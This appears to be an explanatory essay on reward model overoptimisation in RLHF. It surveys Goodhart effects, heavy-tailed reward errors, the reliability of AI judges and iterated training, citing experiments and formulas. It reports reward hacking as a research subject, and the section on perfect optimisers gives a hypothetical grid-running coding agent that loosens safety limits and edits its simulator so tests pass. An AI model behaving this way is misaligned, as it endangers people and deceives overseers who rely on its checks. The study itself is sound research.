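| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
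| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The KL divergence here is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. In every row, value is 31% lower than the score. The simple model therefore predicts that value falls short of the score by a constant proportion and never declines as n increases. Generating 10,000 responses instead of 16 takes 625 times as much computation and roughly doubles the gain.

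Training a policy with a KL penalty gives the same ratio. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ). If scores are normally distributed, this raises their mean by 1/τ without changing the shape of the distribution. The KL divergence is then 1/(2τ²), so the average score rises by √(2 × KL) and value rises by 0.69 times as much. This is one reason researchers often plot results against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d.

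Independent error turns out to be surprisingly harmless in this setting. Suppose the reward is simply V plus an error. The multiplier is then

exp((V + error)/τ) = exp(V/τ) × exp(error/τ)

If the error is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V under the new policy. For a given τ, the policy gains exactly as much value as it would from training on V itself. But it drifts further, because it also moves towards responses whose errors raise their scores. At a correlation of 0.69, it moves about 2.1 times as far in KL divergence for the same gain in value.

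### The decline in the gold score

Real reward models don't behave this well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model, whose scores counted as the true scores. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing.

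They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The labels contained no random error, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores came from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's standard.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimisation, or training past the point where a higher proxy score still brings a higher true score. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

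best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means an earlier and faster decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula must fail very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

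Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell later in optimisation. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies barely beat chance. Collecting four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't improve it. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

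Surprisingly, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without a penalty.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

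| Responses (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the correct answer early on and worse ones later. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores for riddles were imperfect too.

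### Noise or unfamiliar territory

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the best-of-16 example, where selecting on a noisy score partly selects noise. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches responses unlike those in the training data, where the relationship between proxy and truth no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may learn to favour length and give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

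The proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that slope and α as the regressional effect and attribute β mostly to the extremal effect. They also prove that normal, independent noise can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises, so the decline must have another cause.

That last step is sound, but the division between the constants is an interpretation they didn't test separately. They never varied the amount of noise while holding everything else fixed, and a straight line didn't fit the proxy scores well. They also expect confounding, such as the link between length and quality described earlier, to look like regressional error in their data, so the gap between the slopes could reflect both effects.

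Here, the gold model stands for J and the proxy for R. The experiment measures how optimisation widens the gap between R and J. It can't detect effects on the gap between J and V, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

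If policies exploit errors in reward models, a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on about 105,000 comparisons with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 pairs of gold and proxy. Their measure of success was

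gold gain from optimising the proxy / gold gain from optimising the gold model directly

They call the shortfall policy regret. Reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench tended to lead to less regret. The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.75 for best-of-n with n = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO. However, policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy often had very different gold scores.

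The PPO figure of 0.61 in the main results is also less certain than it looks. A separate comparison of KL penalties in the appendix reports 0.48 for the same setting, PPO without a penalty, and 0.67 for PPO with a moderate penalty. All 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

Wen and colleagues then asked how much overoptimisation a given accuracy should imply. If the proxy's only error is independent normal noise, the share of a proxy gain that carries over to the gold reward equals the proxy's reliability, which Sheppard's formula gives from its accuracy. That share should be 21% at 65% accuracy and 79% at 85% accuracy.

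Several of the best-of-n results were far from these predictions. Gold scores hardly fell for any proxy when the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, even those of similar accuracy, when it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Wen and colleagues suggest that other forms of Goodhart's law were involved. The noise was also unlikely to be independent, because the gold and proxy models shared a starting model and most of their training labels.

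A made-up case shows how badly accuracy can mislead. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of responses perfectly, but the other 1% contain some phrase that sends them straight to the top. Their quality is no better or worse than average. Only about one comparison in fifty involves such a response and a normal one, and the model gets half of those right by luck, so its accuracy is 99%. Compare it with the noisy model from the start of this section, which is right about 74% of the time:

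| Responses (n) | Value gained, noisy model (74% accurate) | Value gained, model with a rare fault (99% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.00 |

With 16 responses, the fault affects which one is selected only 15% of the time, but with 1,000, at least one response is almost certain to be faulty, and a faulty response always scores highest. The fault would barely lower accuracy on an ordinary test set, because accuracy weights every pair equally, while optimisation depends on the few highest-scoring responses.

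Wen and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. The most predictive test pairs contrasted middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and top responses with middling ones for PPO, which moves the policy further. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with success on mathematics at 0.61 under best-of-n, but at only 0.15 under PPO. Testing each prompt with five responses instead of two improved the predictions a little, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

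### Errors with heavy tails

The damage optimisation does depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the average size of the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, focus on heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed, but insurance losses and stock returns are often heavy-tailed.

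Suppose a response drawn from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000 but keeps relative probabilities the same among responses above one million and among the rest, the average score rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point rise would need a KL divergence of at least 112.

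The policy in this example gives almost exactly the same responses as before 99.999% of the time, so if the huge scores are errors, the average value of its responses has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, for any target, however high, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. A KL penalty can't reliably prevent this because the penalty on such a policy is close to zero.

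They find the same problem with keeping every response that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value does, the average value of the responses that pass falls back to the starting average as the threshold rises. With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on value, weakening the KL penalty can instead make value arbitrarily high, because of the two exponential factors above.

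To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of text. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also used an automated attack to search for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these strings 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

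Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main problem with these two models. The evidence is incomplete, because no search can cover every possible string and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a policy with enormous reward and no extra value is only one of many that score well, so training may not find it. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but it can introduce error if extreme outcomes matter. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

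### Unbiased errors that depend on quality

Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which should not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of value. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting for high scores fails to raise value even though the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero at every level of value. Value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores most responses perfectly, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose value is within one standard deviation of the average. They state that selecting for ever higher scores brings average value all the way back to where it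 started.

Working through the example gives a slightly different answer, in which average value tends towards 1. A noisy response needs a smaller error to pass a high threshold if its value is near the top of the noisy range, so as the threshold rises, responses with a value close to 1 make up most of those that pass. The errors limit the gain but don't eliminate it, though they would if the noisy range were between −1 and 0.

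Moving the range down again, to between −2 and −1, produces a decline like the one Gao and colleagues observed. The reward model is now erratic only about fairly poor responses:

| Keep responses scoring above | Share of all responses kept | Share of those that are erratically scored | Their average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 22% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 60% | 0.5 |
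| 4 | 0.06% | 94% | −1.0 |

An accurately scored response passes a threshold of 4 only if its value is above 4, which is true of about three responses in 100,000. Poor responses with a large error in their favour are far more common. Something similar could happen with invented references if a reward model sometimes penalises them and sometimes rewards them. It might score those answers correctly on average, but the highest-scoring answers would increasingly be the ones it had rewarded for invented references.

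The decline in this table occurs even though the reward model's errors are unbiased and light-tailed, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with value across the starting policy's responses.

### When the correlation holds only at the start

This example fits the definition of reward hacking that Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give in *Correlated Proxies*. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, usually the starting one, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

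It is possible to work out how far a policy can move before the correlation stops guaranteeing anything. Write the standardised score as

R = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) × error

where ρ is the correlation under the starting policy and the error is uncorrelated with V. The most that any change of policy can raise the average error is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average squared proportional change in the responses' probabilities, taken over the starting policy. It follows that

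gain in value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With a correlation of 0.69 and normal scores, picking the best of 8 responses raises value by at least 0.17 standard deviations, whatever form the errors take. For the best of 16, this lower bound falls to −0.27, so the correlation alone no longer rules out a loss. The gain of 1.22 calculated earlier therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are normal.

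Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence was only 0.0003 but the chi-squared divergence was about 100 million, so a penalty on it would have counted heavily against that policy. However, such a penalty also makes it harder for the policy to adopt a very good response that it rarely gave before.

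### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They suppose that responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with a standard deviation of σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

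gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the √(2 × KL) from the start of this section. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the comparisons give no information about any other responses. Even with perfect knowledge of the relevant ones, the policy can at most choose the best one, and the best of n normal draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average.

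If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise this limit by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests optimising only until K is roughly log(pM), because moving the policy further can't raise the limit. For 300,000 comparisons, K would be about 12.6 if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 1%.

If raters make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same upper limit on the policy's gain applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons can still achieve a gain that grows at the same rate. The errors affect only what share of the limit the policy reaches.

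Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they found the value of n that gave the highest gold score and recorded that peak. They then compared four formulas for how the peak grows with M. These are the results for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

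| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment gives strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but it hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M for this proxy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Adding Bradley–Terry noise, which changed a third of the labels, lowered the R² for √(log M) to 0.95–0.96, and log M then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Reweighting the responses by exp(r/τ) instead of taking the best of n gave almost identical results.

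The good fit doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula. In the theory, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, but every prompt and response in the test was new. Any gain on the test therefore came from generalisation, which the theory includes only through p. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may have come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

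The theory also does not account for a decline. To show that the predicted rate is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the average gold reward given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward under any policy that relies only on those comparisons. Overoptimisation occurs because real reward models do not match this proxy, often because their estimates are overconfident for responses on which they have little data.

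### A limit for perfect optimisers

The most pessimistic result concerns agents that find the best possible policy for a fixed reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes and ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for perfect optimisation to be safe.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold. They expect optimising an arbitrary objective to have terrible results and a policy that knows nothing to be useless but harmless, and they set the threshold between the two. For example, an untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world. They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most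 outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information required:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (bits needed to single out a safe outcome)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, measured for the outcome where that chance is highest. The proxy has to rank outcomes before anyone knows which will be possible. If attainability is low, the proxy needs a long list of safe alternatives, or sooner or later the highest-ranked outcome the agent can reach will be a bad one.

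Suppose true rewards can be at most 1, optimising an arbitrary objective yields a true reward of about 0.01, and the threshold is 0.5. The second factor is then about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is possible one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits of information about the true reward. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so the 160,800 training comparisons from Anthropic's data could supply less than a hundredth of a percent of the information needed. But under the theorem this information can come from any source, and a reward model built on a language model already contains a lot of information about what people want.

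The result depends on strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement could still be enormous, because outcomes within a group are likely to be possible or impossible together. The true rewards must also be unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, the designer must fix the proxy in advance, and the agent must optimise it exactly.

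Language models trained with RLHF don't meet the last condition, since the KL penalty or early stopping keeps them close to a policy that already gives mostly reasonable answers. Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for that case, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will do better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the policies tied for best differ in their actual outcomes. The theorem doesn't show how much optimisation is safe, or how to recognise when more starts to do harm.

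## AI raters and repeated training rounds

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an AI model to compare responses or to mark them against written criteria. Many also repeat the process, collecting new ratings of the trained policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. Both practices add steps between human values and the final policy.

### One rater for the whole dataset

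A developer can ask an AI judge which of two responses people would prefer. The judge's stable opinion is then an extra quantity between J and R. The developer can instead give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to seek urgent care", and reward the policy for the weighted share of criteria its response meets. The rubric then largely replaces raters' judgement, so validity depends on who wrote the criteria and how the judge interprets them.

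In either case, one rater typically labels everything. In the earlier example, the responses accounted for 50% of the variance, raters' lasting individual tastes for 20% and residual error for 30%. Set that total variance to 100, and suppose an AI judge's lasting taste also contributes 20 but its residual error contributes only 5. The judge's repeated ratings of the same responses then correlate at (50 + 20) / (50 + 20 + 5) = 0.93, compared with 0.70 for one person rating twice.

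But the judge's taste affects every label, so the reward model learns that taste, whereas with many raters it would average out their individual tastes. If the reward model learns the judge's opinion perfectly, its correlation with J is 0.85, the same as between one person's settled view and the average view in the earlier example.

An AI judge that correlates with J at 0.85 may track value less well than J does, or better. If J correlates with value at 0.80, and the judge's departures from J are unrelated to the raters' own errors, the judge's correlation with value is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Without that second assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.36 to almost 1. A capable model might catch factual errors that raters miss, or it might reward fluent writing even more than they do.

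Asking the same judge more often removes only its random error. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had small AI judges estimate what share of a population would prefer each response. Using the vote share from 30 repeated judgements instead of 10 lowered one judge's mean squared error only from 0.125 to 0.122, a typical error of about 35 percentage points in both cases. Training the same model to predict the shares lowered the error to 0.076, or about 28 points. The "population" was another AI model playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would match real people.

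### How much AI judges vary

Recent judges still have some random error. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had three models use rubrics to grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each. The last column below is an estimate from the paper's figures, which relies on an answer having a standard deviation of zero when its four totals are identical.

| Judge | Same total in all four runs | Average standard deviation, all answers | Average standard deviation, answers that changed |
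|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1.45 points | 6.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 3.06 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 40% | 5.42 points | 9.0 points |

Even GPT-6 Astra changed the total score of 24% of the answers. How much this matters depends on how widely the answers' true scores vary. If their standard deviation were 15 points, the reliability of a single grading would be at most 0.96 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.82 for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Many training methods compare only answers to the same question, which are usually closer in quality. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the upper limits would be 0.74 and 0.34.

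With greedy decoding, an AI judge always outputs its most probable next word instead of sampling one. Yin and colleagues found that this made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%, compared with sampling answers after long reasoning.

They chose to keep the random variation and filter out the criteria it affected most. During training, the judge applied each criterion five times to each of 16 responses to a prompt. Repeating the verdicts made it possible to estimate

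reliability = response variance / (response variance + judge noise / 5)

Response variance here means stable differences between responses in how often they pass the criterion. The method generally keeps a criterion only if there is at least a 55% probability that its reliability is 0.5 or more.

Filtering raised the average score across five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a policy with 4 billion parameters, and from 43.9% to 47.5% for one with 30 billion. Dropping a similar share of criteria at random lowered the smaller policy's scores, so the gain depended on which criteria were dropped. It also depended on the threshold. Requiring a probability of only 40% removed most of the gain, and requiring 70% made the policy slightly worse than no filtering.

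The same AI model judged both training and test answers, so a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would have scored well on the tests. A blind comparison by human experts is therefore more persuasive. On 100 medical questions, the experts preferred the answer from the policy trained with filtering 72 times and the answer from the policy trained without it 9 times. On 100 finance and law questions, the counts were 79 and 18.

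Yin and colleagues also report that filtering raised one judge's agreement with experts from 72% to 96% on the finance and law criteria. Filtering alone can't explain that rise, because it removed only about 15% of the verdicts, while wrong pass-or-fail verdicts fell from 27.8% of the total to 1.8%. In the filtered condition, experts could also say that a criterion shouldn't count, which makes the two conditions harder to compare.

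### Consistent judges and shared mistakes

An AI rater can be almost perfectly consistent and still be a poor guide to what people think. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small, older models each scored 300 responses three times. Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of the responses the same score every time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people. Those people agreed too closely for noise in their ratings to explain the low correlations. Llama-3-8B also scored the responses an average of 23 points higher than people did on a 100-point scale.

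Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare AI-written research proposals on qualities such as novelty and clarity. Two human researchers also judged 150 of the comparisons, which covered ten topics.

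| Who is compared | Same verdict | Only one declared a tie | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two AI judges | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| The two people | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| People and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| People and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 27.7% | 7.3% |

The two AI judges agreed with each other far more often than the two people did, but most of the gap comes from ties. One person declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, while the other three judges never exceeded 17%. Excluding cases where only one of the two judges declared a tie, the AI judges agreed 92% of the time and the people 81%.

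The attenuation formula offers a rough test for mistakes that AI judges share with each other but not with people. If both groups measure the same thing with unrelated errors, then

corr(AI judge, person) = √(corr(two AI judges) × corr(two people))

A lower correlation would suggest that the AI judges have a standard of their own. By Sheppard's formula, agreement rates of 92% and 81% imply that an AI judge and a person should agree about 86% of the time. With the same ties left out, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 90% of the time. These data therefore show no sign of a separate AI standard. However, the sample is small, and the calculation counts shared ties as agreement. It also can't detect mistakes that people and AI judges share.

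The two AI judges differed on clarity in the full set of 100 topics. When Ma and colleagues compared their own system with a rival, AI Scientist-v2, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured their system in 77% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in 34%, counting a tie as half a win. Repeating the ratings of only one judge would probably not reveal this disagreement.

### Prompts, models and runs

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses generalizability theory to measure such differences. In its worked example, three AI models score the appropriateness of 120 requests written by learners of English, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, making 7,200 scores. Kishore simulated all the data, so the figures illustrate the method and aren't estimates for real judges.

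| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests | 67.5% |
| Models rank the requests differently | 9.5% |
| Run-to-run and other residual variation | 6.7% |
| Some models are stricter | 4.8% |
| Particular pairings of model and wording rank the requests differently | 4.5% |
| Some wordings make the scores stricter | 3.3% |
| Wordings rank the requests differently | 3.2% |
| The effect of wording on strictness depends on the model | 0.5% |

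As with human raters, strictness cancels out when one model with one wording ranks all the requests. For the average over w wordings, m models and r runs, the reliability of the ranking is

P / (P + W/w + M/m + C/(w × m) + E/(w × m × r))

P is the variance between requests. W, M and C are the variances that arise because the ranking of requests changes with the wording, the model and the pairing, respectively. E is the residual variance.

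| Wordings | Models | Runs | Scores per request | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

A researcher who checked one model and wording only by repeating the scores would typically have found a reliability of 0.93 instead of 0.74, because that check counts every repeated quirk of the model and wording as a true difference between requests. Unlimited runs would raise the 0.74 only to 0.80, since they remove only the residual. The estimates for models are also very uncertain because they rest on only three models. The 95% interval for the variance in strictness between models runs from 0.02 to 4.1.

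Kishore also gave all the simulated AI models a bias towards longer requests. The average over four wordings and three models still had a reliability of 0.93, correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and had almost the same mean. The shared bias raised the reliability because it added to the consistent differences between requests. Kishore detected the bias by subtracting the human scores from the AI scores and checking whether the difference depended on length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of extra length. This check works only to the extent that the human scores are free of the bias, because the subtraction cancels any preference for length that people and the models share.

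### Retraining the reward model

The reward model becomes less trustworthy as the policy's responses move away from those in the reward model's training data, whether humans or AI models supply the ratings. In iterated RLHF, developers collect ratings on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again.

Gao and colleagues extended their single-round formula for reinforcement learning, in which a policy at distance d gains d × (α − β × log d), to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

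k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × log k. The peak gain also becomes k times as large and occurs k times as far from the starting policy. The peak gain can't grow indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

The term with α doesn't change, so the formula predicts less overoptimisation but no reduction in regressional error, the shortfall from selecting on noise. This prediction partly follows from the assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. If developers pool the ratings from all rounds, the extra data may reduce random error in the reward model and so change α, but a bias that raters share would still be in every round's labels.

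In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but gains slowed after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

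Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also robust, whereas policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. These results agree with the direction of Gao and colleagues' prediction but don't test the formula, because distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts.

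Reward models can quickly go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a production system's reward models usually predicted only 55–60% of preferences in later batches of ordinary chat data, and 50–55% in interactive chats. Adding one batch of ordinary chats to the training set raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2%. If the test comparisons were separate from the training ones, much of the original shortfall came from the outdated reward model rather than from noise in the labels.

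### Alignment collapse

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can also fail to stop reward hacking. Training moves the policy partly towards responses that the reward model overrates, so raters mostly see those responses in the next round. Retraining may correct their scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model overrates. They call this alignment collapse.

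They trace the problem to something that standard training ignores, which is that today's responses help determine tomorrow's reward model. Taking this into account changes what the policy should maximise:

effective reward = current reward + effect of training on this response on the policy's average reward

The second term is too expensive to calculate exactly for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore approximate it by considering only how retraining on a response would change that response's own score. In the simplest case, the correction is

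−(reward − true value) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how readily the response's score moves during training. The correction makes overrated responses less attractive and underrated ones more attractive. Because nobody can observe the true value, another proposed version uses the change in score between the two latest reward models. If a response's score fell after retraining, the earlier score was probably too high.

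In practice, this correction treats whatever the labels indicate as the "true value". If raters wrongly favour confident answers, retraining raises the scores of those answers, and the correction makes them more attractive too. The correction can reduce the gap between R and J but not the gap between J and V.

Collapse was clearest in small simulations. In one, a policy chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected value. The reward model was linear and couldn't represent how those numbers truly determined value, and each update used only the latest response. With standard training, the policy increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, but with corrected training it ended near the best choice.

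Another simulation used a small neural network as the reward model and kept only the latest 50 examples. Standard training again stayed well short of the best result, but giving the network eight times as many units per layer largely solved the problem. Keeping all past examples also brought standard training close to the best result, but keeping 500 instead of 50 didn't reliably help. Collapse may therefore mainly threaten reward models that are too simple or are trained without the data from earlier rounds, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all the data works best.

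Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 short iterations. A frozen model supplied the preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response. Another AI model then compared the answers the trained policies gave to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
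|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses the last two reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The method with the larger advantage would be hard for real developers to use, because it requires querying the source of the labels about every candidate response. Some of its gain may come from that extra information. The more practical version has a much smaller advantage (p = 0.029, one-sided), based on a single training run. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so it doesn't show that standard training made the language model worse.

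### Keeping comparisons informative

Repeated rounds can also make ratings less reliable if the policy's responses become closer in quality. If the true variance halved after each round, a rater's reliability would fall from 0.66 in the first round to 0.20 in the fourth, and a developer would need to average about eight times as many ratings to get the same reliability as before. AI judges have the same problem, since their random error also becomes larger relative to the differences between responses.

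The decline is avoidable because developers choose which responses to compare. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, both responses came from the latest policy, so the differences between them were likely to shrink. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared each selected response with one from a fixed model. Developers could also generate many responses and pair ones that probably differ in quality. However, such easy comparisons reveal little about which of the policy's best responses is better. Mixing easy and close comparisons would keep some labels reliable while still covering the responses that the next policy is likely to produce.

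### Rounds that end with human ratings

Experiments on repeated rounds have relied heavily on simulated raters. Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model to produce both the labels and the final scores, and Gauthier and colleagues used AI models for both in their language-model test. *CharacterFlywheel* covers real repeated rounds, but its accuracy figures compare reward models with recorded preferences and don't measure how the policy's errors accumulate.

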